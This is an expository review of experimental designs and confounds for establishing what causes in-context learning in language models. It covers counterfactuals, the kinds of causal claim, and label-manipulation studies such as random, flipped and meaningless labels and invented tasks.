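# Establishing what causes in-context learning in language models: confounds and experimental designs

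## In-context learning and what a causal claim about it says

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Developers produce one by pretraining, in which the network predicts each token in an enormous body of text, the pretraining corpus, from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, they adjust the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. Most current language models are transformers, which consist of stacked layers. These layers contain attention heads, units that move information from earlier positions in the text to the current one.

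After pretraining, a model can get better at a task within a single prompt, although its weights stay as they are. Suppose someone gives a model this text to continue:

> Review: I laughed the whole way through. Label: positive. Review: Two hours I will never get back. Label: negative. Review: The ending alone is worth the ticket. Label:

The right continuation is "positive". The two labelled reviews are called demonstrations. If the model gets more such queries right with the demonstrations than without them, it shows in-context learning, which is an improvement at a task because of information in the prompt, with no change to the weights.

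In-context learning accounts for much of the usefulness of language models, but it also worries people who work on safety. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out that people use it to steer models, build agents and get round safeguards, and that nobody can predict well how a prompt will change a model's behaviour without understanding how in-context learning works.

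Language models are trained to predict the next token, not explicitly to learn in context, so something about the corpus, the network's design or the course of training must produce this ability. Anwar and colleagues list which properties of large text datasets are responsible as an open research question. Azizian and Hasan (2025), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, still write that the driving factors "remain poorly understood", and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, describes in-context learning similarly. Part of the difficulty is that researchers use "responsible", "drives" and "underlies" for several quite different relations.

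### Two training runs that differ in one feature

Imagine a research group that suspects that pages listing one pair after another in the same format, such as quiz sheets, glossaries and bilingual word lists, cause in-context learning. The group trains two models of the same size for the same time, one in Run A and one in Run B. Run A uses an ordinary corpus. For Run B, the group cuts the paired pages in that corpus into single pairs and scatters the pairs among other documents, so both corpora contain the same words in the same quantities. After training, the model from Run A answers 78 of 100 sentiment prompts correctly, and the model from Run B answers 66.

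To say that the paired pages caused the difference is to make a claim about what Run A would have yielded if the group had cut up its corpus too. That result is a counterfactual, because it never happened and nobody has seen it. Hernán and Robins (2020), in *Causal Inference*, a textbook written mainly for health and social scientists, introduce the idea with a patient named Zeus, who dies five days after a heart transplant. The transplant killed Zeus if he would otherwise have lived. In their notation, Y<sup>a=1</sup> is the outcome with the treatment and Y<sup>a=0</sup> is the outcome without it, and the treatment has an effect on an individual when the two differ. Investigators can observe only one of these outcomes for each individual, so they usually estimate the average effect instead, which is the mean of Y<sup>a=1</sup> minus the mean of Y<sup>a=0</sup>, each taken over the same whole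 population.

Unlike a doctor comparing treatments, the group can start both runs from the same seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights. This reduces the role of chance but doesn't remove it. From the first altered batch onward, the two networks receive different updates, and small differences can grow, so the 12-point gap mixes the effect of the paired pages with luck. The group therefore needs to average over several seeds, much as a doctor needs more than one patient.

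What the group did to the corpus is an intervention: it changed one factor and held the others fixed. This is harder than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a "surgical" change, one that can reach the outcome only by way of the factor under study, and gives four conditions for it. They translate readily to the two runs:

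- The edit alone must settle whether the corpus has the feature. It does not if copies of the same quiz sheets survive elsewhere in the text.
- The edit must not affect accuracy by another route. Stray pairs in the middle of other documents make those documents less coherent, which might harm the model whatever the paired pages do.
- The decision to edit must not depend on anything else that affects accuracy, as it would if the group cut up the corpus only for runs with a small budget.
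- The edit must leave the other causes of accuracy, such as the length of training, where they were.

The encyclopedia's example for the second condition is a drug that does nothing, given to patients who recover because they expect it to work. Medical researchers control for this expectation with a placebo. The group can similarly add a matched control run, using a corpus in which it has scattered the same amount of ordinary prose and left the paired pages whole.

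Suppose the group cannot afford any training, so it downloads two finished models from companies whose corpora contain many and few paired pages, respectively. The first company's model does better. But that company is also richer, and it used its money both to license many textbooks, which are full of paired pages, and to train a larger network for longer. Money is then a confounder, a factor that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, so that the two go together without one causing the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the classic example of a barometer, whose reading goes with storms because atmospheric pressure affects both, although turning the dial by hand does not cause a storm. The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing a value from setting it by writing P(Y | X = x) for the probability of Y given that someone observes X to be x, and P(Y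 | do(X = x)) for its probability given that someone sets X to x.

Observing a treatment and setting it can give different answers, as in an invented family of 20 in Hernán and Robins. Of the 13 relatives who receive heart transplants, 7 die, compared with 3 of the 7 who don't, so transplants look dangerous. But 10 of the 20 would have died if everyone had received a transplant, and 10 would have died if nobody had, so the average effect is zero. One would expect such a gap if the sicker relatives got the hearts.

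Randomly assigning a corpus to each training run keeps budget, hardware, engineers' skill and any other potential confounder from systematically favouring one corpus. Randomization balances these factors only on average over many runs, so with two runs, chance may easily give one corpus every advantage.

A mediator, by contrast, lies on the path from cause to effect. For example, the paired pages may lead the network to form certain attention heads, which then produce the right labels. Comparing only models with equally strong heads would then remove the effect being studied. Confounders and mediators can look identical in a table of correlations, so a researcher has to know or assume something about the direction of causation to tell them apart.

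### Four kinds of causal claim

The two imagined runs concern the corpus, but many causal claims about in-context learning are about something else, so it helps to name each kind.

A prompt claim is a claim that some feature of the prompt changes the model's answer. Researchers test it by altering the prompt and leaving the weights alone, which takes little enough compute to do thousands of times. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which researchers tried all 24 orders of four demonstrations. Accuracy depended on the order, and an order that worked well for one model did not necessarily work well for another.

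A component claim is that some part of the trained network is in use when the model does the task. Researchers test this by interfering with the part while the model runs. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) presents a method for finding attention heads whose output carries a compact representation of the task shown in the prompt (function-vector heads). Yin and Steinhardt (2025) adopted the method and describe its steps in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*. They shuffle the answers among the demonstrations in a prompt, replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts, and record how much the probability of the correct answer rises. A head that restores the answer is a mediator between the demonstrations and the output. In an ablation, researchers instead disable a part and check whether the model does worse.

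A stage claim is the claim that in-context learning would not have arisen if training had not passed through a certain stage. To test it, researchers must intervene in training and see whether the ability still develops.

An origin claim is a claim that a feature of the training corpus or of the model's design produces in-context learning. The group with the quiz sheets wanted to establish a claim of this kind, and Anwar and colleagues ask about the same kind of claim.

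Good evidence for one kind of claim does not establish a claim of another kind. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies Pearl's three-rung ladder to this problem. The lowest rung covers claims that A and B occur together, the middle rung covers claims that changing A changes B, and the highest covers claims that changing A would have changed B in a particular case. Evidence on one rung does not justify a claim on the next. An ablation that lowers accuracy is middle-rung evidence that this alteration changes behaviour on the prompts tested. It does not show whether the disabled part is the mechanism or one of several. Researchers can also run a sound middle-rung experiment for any of the four kinds of claim and still intervene on the wrong thing.

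Component claims and stage claims are the easiest to confuse. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had behaved earlier in training as induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. In the models whose history they traced, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. They conjecture that induction heads are a stepping stone to function-vector heads, and suggest removing induction heads during training to check this. Disabling the induction heads that remain in the finished model cannot settle whether training could have done without them earlier. Nor does a finished model's reliance on a head show that training needed that head, because training might have found a substitute if the head had been blocked.

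A stage claim does not establish an origin claim either. Even if training has to pass through some stage, any of a dozen features of the corpus might bring that stage about. A successful origin experiment, similarly, does not show which parts of the network produce the effect. The most tempting mistake is probably to infer origins from the effects of prompts. Demonstrations in a consistent format may help a finished model a great deal, but this does not show that the model gained its ability to learn from them because the corpus contained consistently formatted pages.

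### Necessary, sufficient and contributing causes

"Produces" is ambiguous too. A feature is necessary if the ability never develops without it, and sufficient if the ability always develops with it. Hardly anything is sufficient alone. In a simplified example from Hernán and Robins, a heart transplant kills only patients who are allergic to the anaesthetic. The transplant and the allergy together are a sufficient cause of death, and pancreatic cancer is another that requires neither. Paired pages might work like the transplant. They might lead to in-context learning when combined with a large enough network and long enough training, while some other feature of text might also lead to it when combined with other conditions. Paired pages would then be a contributing cause, which makes the ability more likely or stronger in some circumstances without being necessary or sufficient by itself.

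The average effect of a contributing cause depends on how often the other causes it acts with are present. If 10% of patients have the allergy instead of 1%, the fatal combination is ten times as common, so transplants do more harm on average even though the procedure is the same. Similarly, one group could find that a corpus feature matters greatly and another that it hardly matters, and both could be right if their networks or the rest of their corpora differed.

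Redundant features can also mislead a researcher. If a corpus has two features that would each be enough to produce in-context learning, removing either one alone changes nothing, and the researcher may conclude that neither has an effect. Removing a feature tests whether it is necessary in that corpus. To test whether it is sufficient, given the rest of the set-up, the researcher has to add it to a corpus where in-context learning does not otherwise develop.

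One clear exception is enough to refute a claim of necessity. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) reports in-context learning in models of genomes, which suggests that human language is not required. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) reports that a model trained without a natural corpus, on sequences generated through self-play, made consistent gains on all six in-context tasks tested, including recalling the partner of an item seen earlier and reversing a string.

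The same experiments count against a claim of sufficiency. Models trained on strings from probabilistic context-free grammars (sets of rewriting rules, applied at random, that generate nested patterns) recalled paired items well but showed little ability on the other tasks. Models trained on a second kind of fixed artificial data, from a method called universal prior pretraining, showed little sign of effective in-context learning. Structured artificial sequences are evidently not sufficient on their own. The evidence against necessity applies only to the tasks tested, since a model trained without any English can learn to reverse a string from its prompt but could hardly classify film reviews.

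### Two ways to measure the outcome

A causal claim about in-context learning needs an outcome, and researchers use two. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) connects them with two conceptions of in-context learning: doing a particular task from a few examples, and predicting text better as the preceding context gets longer.

Few-shot accuracy, which belongs to the first conception, is the share of correct answers when the prompt contains a few demonstrations. Yin and Steinhardt put 10 demonstrations and one query into each prompt and used 100 prompts for each of 19 tasks. If a model gives the right label on 78 of 100 sentiment prompts, its few-shot accuracy is 78%. This figure alone doesn't measure in-context learning, because it includes answers the model could get right without demonstrations. If the same model gets 70 right with no demonstrations,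 adding them has raised its accuracy by 8 points. The other 70 points come from guesswork (random guessing between two labels would get about 50) and from latent knowledge, which is what the model already knew about the task from training.

Token-loss difference belongs to the second conception, and takes a little arithmetic. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, in units called nats. A probability of 0.055 means a loss of about 2.9 nats and a probability of 0.082 a loss of about 2.5. Researchers average the loss over many texts at an early position, usually token 50, and at a late one, usually token 500, and subtract:

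token-loss difference = loss at token 50 − loss at token 500 = 2.9 − 2.5 = 0.4 nats

Since e<sup>0.4</sup> is about 1.5, the model typically gives the true token half as much probability again once it has the longer context. A value of 0.4 is realistic: Olsson and colleagues saw the difference climb from under 0.15 nats to roughly 0.4 within a narrow window early in training, in models with more than one layer. (They define their score as token 500 minus token 50, which makes it negative. Yin and Steinhardt reversed the sign so that higher means better.)

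Few-shot accuracy and token-loss difference do not always change together, although Olsson and colleagues supposed that on average they do. Yin and Steinhardt disabled attention heads in 12 models. Disabling the function-vector heads greatly reduced few-shot accuracy but had much less effect on token-loss difference. In the larger models, disabling the induction heads showed the opposite pattern, though the gap between the two interventions' effects on token-loss difference shrank as models grew. The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning was therefore roughly right for token-loss difference and wrong for few-shot accuracy. The measures can differ because later tokens become easier to predict even without demonstrations, since by token 500 a text has usually established its characters' names, its terminology and its author's habits, and phrases have begun to recur.

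Each measure can also mislead. Token-loss difference is relative, so it gives the same score to a model whose loss falls from 2.9 to 2.5 and a much better one whose loss falls from 2.4 to 2.0. Few-shot accuracy gives no credit for partly correct answers. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right independently with probability 0.5, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. This rises to 33% at a probability of 0.8 and 77% at 0.95. Steady improvement in per-token accuracy can therefore look like a sudden leap in ability, a point Zhou and colleagues take from earlier critics of claims about emergent abilities. They add that the field lacks a criterion designed specifically for in-context learning.

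A single cause may also affect different aspects of in-context learning in different ways. In Azizian and Hasan's theory, pretraining distributions with heavy tails, in which rare cases make up a substantial share, help a model pick out the right task when conditions shift but hurt its generalization, especially when data are scarce. So a study has to state its outcome before anyone can judge its causal claim. Another group can't check "Paired pages cause in-context learning" until the claim names a measurable outcome, as in "Paired pages raise few-shot accuracy on these tasks by 12 points."

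### Why most of the evidence is correlational

Zhou and colleagues observe that most conclusions about what influences in-context learning rest on correlations, because a researcher would have to control so many variables at once. The same developer chooses a model's training text, its size and the length of training, all to get the best model the budget allows. Nobody assigns corpora to models at random. Any two released models therefore differ in many decisions that have common causes, as in the example of the group with the two downloads.

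Outsiders often cannot see what a model was trained on, since many developers do not release their corpora. Anwar and colleagues note that the most capable models are available only as a service, through an interface that accepts prompts and returns output, and that this limits independent audits. It also limits which causal claims outsiders can test, because they can intervene on the prompt but not on the model's components, training or corpus.

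Origin experiments are also expensive. Trying a different prompt takes seconds, but an origin experiment requires a complete training run for every condition, and more than one to distinguish the effect from chance. Testing every combination of four corpus features, each present or absent, requires 16 corpora, and using three seeds for each brings the total to 48 runs. Hardly anyone would pay for that many runs at the scale of a commercial model to settle a scientific question.

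Even with unlimited money, researchers would struggle to isolate the effect of one feature of natural text, because its features vary together. Anwar and colleagues drew several candidate causes from earlier experiments, mostly in simple settings. These included the diversity of tasks in the data, compositional structure, and burstiness, the tendency of a token to occur in clusters. A manual on beekeeping may use the word "propolis" twenty times in one chapter, though the word almost never appears in other books. The same manual contains instructions in a fixed format, a glossary, and tables that pair symptoms with diseases. A researcher who removes the manual to reduce burstiness also removes the instructions, glossary, and tables.

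Anwar and colleagues therefore ask which of the candidate properties large text datasets have and, if they have them all, which are "actually responsible for ICL in LLMs". Researchers can partly answer the first question by measuring properties such as burstiness in an open corpus like The Pile. Task diversity is harder to measure because there is no obvious way to count the tasks in unstructured text. For such properties, Anwar and colleagues propose that researchers build synthetic text datasets in which they control the properties, then observe whether in-context learning emerges, to find its necessary and sufficient conditions.

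The proposal deals with confounding at its source, because the researcher decides which properties the training corpus has. But a property that is sufficient to produce in-context learning in an artificial corpus may contribute very little in a natural one, where some other property already produces it. Anwar and colleagues themselves warn that findings from toy settings such as linear regression may not transfer to real language models.

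## Separating learning from the prompt from what the model already knew

Suppose the group with the quiz sheets repeats its two runs with enough seeds to rule out chance, and the 12-point gap in few-shot accuracy remains. The paired pages then improve accuracy, but perhaps not by improving in-context learning. A model may learn more vocabulary from an intact word list than from the same pairs scattered among other documents. It would then be better at recognizing words that express approval, and would label more film reviews correctly even if the demonstrations only indicated that the task was to label film reviews.

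Subtracting the score without demonstrations removes only part of this problem, because the remaining gain could come from either task recognition or task learning. In task recognition, the model uses the prompt to identify a task it already knows, then applies that knowledge. In task learning, it learns from the demonstrations to map inputs to answers using a rule it did not already apply.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, give a formal condition for pure recognition. The model's answer y to a query x may depend on which inputs x<sub>i</sub> and which labels y<sub>i</sub> occur in the prompt, but not on which label goes with which input:

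p(y | x, {(x<sub>i</sub>, y<sub>i</sub>)}) = p(y | x, {x<sub>i</sub>}, {y<sub>i</sub>})

When the prompt's labels are correct, a model can answer "positive" for the query "The ending alone is worth the ticket" either by recognizing a task it already knew or by learning the task from the prompt, so a right answer doesn't show which it did. Researchers therefore change the prompt so that recognition and learning lead to different answers.

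| Prompt | Demonstrations | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from the pairing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | positive, if the model can tell what the task is | a guess |
| Correct labels | "I laughed the whole way through": positive; "Two hours I will never get back": negative | positive | positive |
| Random labels | the same reviews, with labels drawn by lot | positive | a guess |
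| Flipped labels | "I laughed...": negative; "Two hours...": positive | positive | negative |
| Meaningless labels | "I laughed...": foo; "Two hours...": bar | a guess | foo |
| Invented task | new material, sorted by a rule the model cannot have met | a guess | whatever the rule gives |

Each alteration also changes more than the balance between recognition and learning, and these side effects cause much of the disagreement in this literature.

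### No demonstrations

The zero-shot baseline keeps the query and any written instruction but removes the demonstrations, and with them the pairing of inputs with answers, the examples of typical inputs, the list of permitted answers and the layout. A gain over this baseline shows that demonstrations help, but not how they help.

A low zero-shot score does not prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge either. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, whether pairs of questions from the website Quora were paraphrases. It got 40.6% right without demonstrations, which is worse than a coin toss, and 78.4% with eight correctly labelled demonstrations. Eight demonstrations with every label wrong still raised the score to 71.6%, so most of the gain on this dataset did not require correct labels.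 The model evidently already had knowledge of paraphrase that the instruction alone did not elicit.

### Random labels

Assigning labels at random to the examples in a prompt removes the pairing between inputs and labels but keeps the inputs, the label words and the layout the same. If accuracy doesn't change, the model's recognition of a task it already knew is enough to explain that accuracy.

Min, Lyu and colleagues made this the best-known experiment in the field with *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). They tested six language models with between 774 million and 175 billion parameters. They used each model in two ways, choosing labels either by the probability of the label given the text ("direct") or by the probability of the text given the label ("channel"), and counted the resulting combinations as 12 models. They used 26 datasets, 16 for classification and 10 for multiple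 choice, but tested the two largest models on only six of them. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations.

Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered nearly all the models' scores by 0 to 5 points. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The score of a model with extra training in learning from demonstrations fell the least, by under 1 point.

Other changes to the demonstrations lowered scores more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they compared. Replacing the label words with random English words lowered the direct models' scores by 5 to 16 points but hardly affected the channel models. Demonstrations that did not alternate inputs and labels gave results about the same as no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues concluded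 that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt if learning is strictly defined as picking up the correspondence between inputs and labels. They allowed that adapting to the inputs, labels and layout might count as learning in a broader sense.

Some effects were much larger than the averages. One model lost nearly 14 points on a dataset of financial news. In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) also objected to using accuracy as the measure. If random labels lower a model's probability for "positive" from 0.95 to 0.60, it still answers "positive", so its accuracy doesn't change. They therefore recorded the log-likelihood of the correct label on nine tasks, for every number of demonstrations that fit in the prompt.

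Random labels then almost always hurt performance when a model could do the task at all. For Llama-2-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, using correct labels instead of random ones improved the score on film reviews by 0.51 nats, which makes the model's typical probability for the right answer about two-thirds higher. The gain was 0.80 nats on sorting news by topic, but only 0.04 on one paraphrase dataset.

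Kossen and colleagues offer three further reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little effect from random labels. The effect grows with the number of demonstrations, and Min and colleagues stopped at 16. It also grows with model size, and only one of their models had more than 20 billion parameters. Finally, on some tasks their models may have been close to guessing even with correct labels, so random labels could not have lowered accuracy much.

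If a model's score falls when the labels in the prompt are randomized, the pairing of inputs with labels affects its answers. However, the size of the fall does not measure how much the model learns from correct pairs. As Kossen and colleagues note, a capable model may detect that the labels are arbitrary and give arbitrary answers itself. Its score would then understate how well it can do by recognizing a task it already knows.

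### Flipped labels

Flipping every label keeps the inputs, label words and layout unchanged and, unlike randomizing the labels, leaves a consistent rule to learn. But this rule contradicts what the model already knew. The test therefore measures whether learning can override that knowledge, which is a stricter requirement than learning alone.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested five model families on prompts with 16 demonstrations per class, flipping a growing share of the labels. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that follows the flipped demonstrations scores below 50%. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. Reversing every answer would have given a score of 9.7%, so the model reversed most of its answers.

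Smaller models mostly stayed above 50%. The original GPT-3 models, including the largest with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about 50%. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override prior knowledge emerges with scale. Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, weakened this ability. The base versions of Google's PaLM scored as low as 31% on flipped labels, while the tuned versions did no worse than random guessing.

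A model can score 50% with flipped labels either because it learned nothing from the prompt and knew nothing beforehand, or because learning and prior knowledge had equal and opposite effects. Distinguishing these cases also requires the score with correct labels. In Krishna Kumar's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 92.5% of film reviews correctly after eight correct demonstrations and 47.4% after eight flipped ones. The pairing of reviews with labels therefore changed the score by 45 points.

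Krishna Kumar nevertheless concludes that models of 1 to 12 billion parameters cannot flip their labels, partly because a "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, but the two always differ, so the rate would be zero for any model. The experiment does show that eight demonstrations did not get the model to follow the flipped rule reliably.

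More demonstrations help models learn flipped labels, up to a point. Kossen and colleagues fit as many demonstrations as they could into the prompt and found that models predicted flipped labels clearly better than chance, including models that Wei and colleagues would have expected to ignore them. But the improvement levelled off, and the predictions stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, even when the prompt said that the labels were flipped. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that even models of 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, some of them not transformers, improved with flipped demonstrations on tasks that depend on understanding a given text.

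### Labels without meaning

If flipping the labels makes the test too hard, researchers can use labels that the model doesn't already associate with the task. Replacing "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar" removes the conflict with what the model learned in training, while keeping the inputs, the layout and a consistent rule. A model that only recognizes tasks would score no better than chance, because its training didn't link good reviews to "foo".

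In Wei and colleagues' experiments, this substitution lowered performance a lot in small models but only a little in large ones. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM stayed near chance at 8 and 62 billion parameters and rose well above it at 540 billion. Instruction tuning had hurt performance with flipped labels, but it helped here. The tuned 8-billion-parameter PaLM beat the untuned one by 9.6 points. The same training can evidently make a model better at learning a new pairing of inputs and labels while making it less likely to override one it already knew.

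Pan and colleagues compared random labels with meaningless ones on 16 classification datasets, using three families of models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. With random labels, even the smallest models scored well above chance (by about 10 points for the smallest GPT-3, with eight demonstrations), but accuracy hardly rose with model size or with more demonstrations. With numbers as labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had. Large models improved steadily as demonstrations were added, and with 32 demonstrations the largest scored well above their random-label accuracy. They interpret this as a difference between recognizing a task, which small models can already do and larger ones do little better, and learning a task, which comes with scale.

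Subtracting one curve from the other in their comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the wording of the prompts changed too. The prompts with random labels used natural wording that revealed the task, whereas the prompts with meaningless labels used a bare template that did not.

Labels chosen to be meaningless can still carry some meaning. Pan and colleagues found that even "0" is associated with "negative", presumably because of the words it appears with in ordinary text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scores 70% when 0 stands for bad reviews and 54% when it stands for good ones. A researcher who tested only one assignment would overestimate the model's learning with the first or underestimate it with the second. Pan and colleagues drew a new assignment at random for every prompt, which would give an average of 62% here. This balances the bias across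 prompts, but each prompt is still biased. Letters and numbers also worked better than symbols such as "@" and "#", possibly because they are more common in the training corpus. A researcher can check a pair of labels by swapping them, as Kossen and colleagues did with A and B. Their models learned both assignments about equally easily, more slowly than they learned the ordinary labels but faster than they learned those labels when flipped.

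A model may also score low with foo and bar because it can't identify what the labels are based on. The words "positive" and "negative" indicate that the labels are based on sentiment. With foo and bar, the model has to work out whether the demonstrations differ in sentiment, topic, length or something else, and it may fail to do so even if it could have learned which label goes with which sentiment.

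The size threshold has since moved. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied three base models of 3 to 4 billion parameters that learn the labels foo and bar from a dozen demonstrations. When they swapped the two labels throughout a prompt, the models' preference swapped too. They also replaced the sentence in a single demonstration but kept its label. Using a sentence of the opposite class, such as a complaint instead of a compliment, reduced the correct label's lead by 2.87 nats. A matched control, a different sentence of the same class and length, changed the lead by only 0.08 nats.

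So the model used almost nothing about each sentence except its class. It could already tell complaints from compliments, and it learned from the prompt only which label goes with which class. With two classes, this is a single yes-or-no fact, and the rest of the performance comes from latent knowledge. "Learning a new mapping" accurately describes such a result, as long as readers don't take it to mean that the model learned what a complaint is from a dozen lines.

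### Why recognition and learning do not add up

We can't reliably divide in-context learning into recognition and learning by attributing the gain with random labels to recognition and the gain with meaningless labels to learning, then treating the two together as the whole effect. An invented example shows why.

If chance accuracy is 50% and a model scores 90% with correct labels, 80% with random labels and 60% with meaningless ones, recognition seems to contribute 30 points and learning 10, which add up to the full gain of 40. But if another model scores 90%, 85% and 75% under the same conditions, the corresponding gains are 35 and 25 points. These add up to 60, although demonstrations with correct labels raise the model's accuracy only 40 points above chance.

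The surplus arises because the model can get some reviews right either by recognition or by learning. Assume that it either solves a query or guesses with a 50% chance of being right. A score of 85% then means that it solves 70% of the queries and guesses half of the remaining 30% correctly. Similarly, 75% means that it solves 50%, and 90% means that it solves 80%. If it can solve 70% by recognition and 50% by learning, but only 80% with both available, then 40% of the queries must be solvable either way. There is no fact about which ability produced those answers, because either would have been enough.

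Even in the first model, the sum of the two scores proves little, because two opposing effects can cancel. Overlap between recognition and learning pushes the sum above the total. But recognition may also help learning by directing the model to the relevant property of the inputs, which pushes the sum below the total. Random labels may also harm recognition, and a bare template may harm learning, so neither score need equal what the ability would contribute on its own. It is therefore better to report the score under each kind of prompt than to claim that in-context learning is, say, three-quarters recognition.

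To support an origin claim, the group with the quiz sheets should therefore run the whole series of prompts on the models from both runs. If training on intact paired pages raises scores equally with correct and random labels, and leaves scores with meaningless labels unchanged, it has probably improved latent knowledge or its recognition. If it raises scores with meaningless labels, the case for better learning from the prompt is much stronger, though the group would still want to check that the models distinguish the classes equally well.

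### Tasks invented for the test

All the experiments so far reuse familiar tasks, mostly from public benchmarks that may have leaked into the pretraining corpus. Inventing a task avoids this and, unlike changing the labels, replaces everything at once, including the inputs. Success is then stronger evidence of learning, but failure is harder to interpret because the material may be too strange or the rule too difficult.

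Kossen and colleagues asked models to identify the writer of each message in a private exchange between two of the researchers. No training corpus could have contained the answers. All but one of the models did better than chance, and larger Llama-2 models did better than smaller ones. The models may well have already known in general how writers differ, but they had to learn these two writers' habits from the prompt.

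Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, went further and replaced natural language in the inputs with randomly chosen tokens. They tested several Llama models and the Pythia models, a public series with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the input contains a string of random tokens, then other random tokens, then the first string again without its last token, which the model has to supply. Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters got over 90% right, and they could not have memorized the sequences from training data because the sequences were randomly generated.

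However, small complications lowered accuracy surprisingly far. When Niu and colleagues inserted ten random tokens into the string, different ones each time, the largest Pythia model's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 70.7%. In another task, the demonstrations showed that the answer was always the token at a certain position in a list of four. The same model scored 78% for the first position and 90% for the last, but only 22% and 30% for the two in between, close to the 25% expected from guessing. A program written for this task would be expected to work as well in the middle of the list as at the ends.

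The models also copied tokens less well the rarer they were, with a correlation of −0.76 for the largest Pythia. Rarity was measured by a token's rank in the model's vocabulary, a rough proxy for frequency. In contrast, Olsson and colleagues had described pattern copying as independent of what the tokens are. Niu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is neither mere memorization nor the execution of a symbolic algorithm.

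Copying random tokens is also a task that is new in form but familiar in structure. The particular sequence has never occurred before, but ordinary text often repeats names, refrains, quotations and lines of code. A model that has learned to continue a repeated phrase can continue a repeated string of nonsense without learning anything from the prompt except the string itself. Using an invented sequence therefore rules out a memorized answer, but the model may still have learned in training that it should copy.

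Formal languages give researchers more control over structure. A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) built nine tasks from formal languages, such as deciding whether a string contains an even number of zeros, whether one half of a string is the reverse of the other, and whether a series of moves leads out of a maze. The study tested four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE) with between 0 and 100 demonstrations, collecting 1.89 million predictions per model. None is a reasoning model, which works through intermediate steps by default before answering.

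Average scores usually peaked at 50 to 100 demonstrations, many more than the handful that "few-shot" suggests. The peaks ranged from 94% for spotting a fixed pattern in a string to 16% for working out the balance in a vending machine, the only task that was not a yes-or-no question. Checking the way out of a maze reached only 63%, although it is formally the same type of task as spotting the pattern. When de Wynter replaced the written instructions with random words, scores started low but nearly caught up with those for the real instructions as demonstrations were added, so the demonstrations were evidently enough to convey the task.

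On a task about joining two parts of a path through a maze, the average score with demonstrations and no instructions rose from 9% with two demonstrations to 77% with a hundred. The question has only two possible answers, so a model that knew nothing about mazes would get about 50% by guessing. A score of 9% means that most replies were not in the required form, and de Wynter counted those as wrong. Many of the 68 points therefore probably came from learning how to reply, not from learning the rule.

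Accuracy fell as the test inputs grew less like the demonstrations, most steeply when the prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense but is not robust, because the models rely on regularities in the prompt that do not always hold elsewhere.

Knowing what another way of learning achieves with the same examples helps in judging whether a score in such a task is low. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared in-context learning with fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights by training it further on the examples. They wrote grammars that generate strings of digits, letters or other tokens, and gave the same strings, without labels or instructions, to 18 open models of 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, either in the prompt or as training data.

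The test was whether a model assigns a higher probability to a new valid string than to an almost identical one with a single error. The score is the chance that it ranks a random valid string above a random faulty one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. The number of examples accounts for some of this difference, but fine-tuning usually scored higher even with equal numbers of examples. The same networks can master the grammar when their weights change, so a lack of capacity does not explain their poorer results in context.

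Ghosh and colleagues then varied the grammar and the tokens separately. Changing the tokens affected in-context learning more than changing the grammar did. The model they used for this comparison did worst with tokens it had rarely seen in pretraining, even with the same grammar. If it had been learning only the abstract rules, the choice of tokens should not have mattered.

### Where the results disagree

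Much of the dispute between Min and colleagues and their critics stems from differences in the number of demonstrations, the size of the models and the measure used. The pairing of inputs with labels looks almost irrelevant when researchers use 16 demonstrations, models mostly under 20 billion parameters, and accuracy as the measure, but it clearly matters when they use longer prompts, larger models or probabilities. These results are compatible, but the later work refutes the general conclusion that models do not learn from the pairing.

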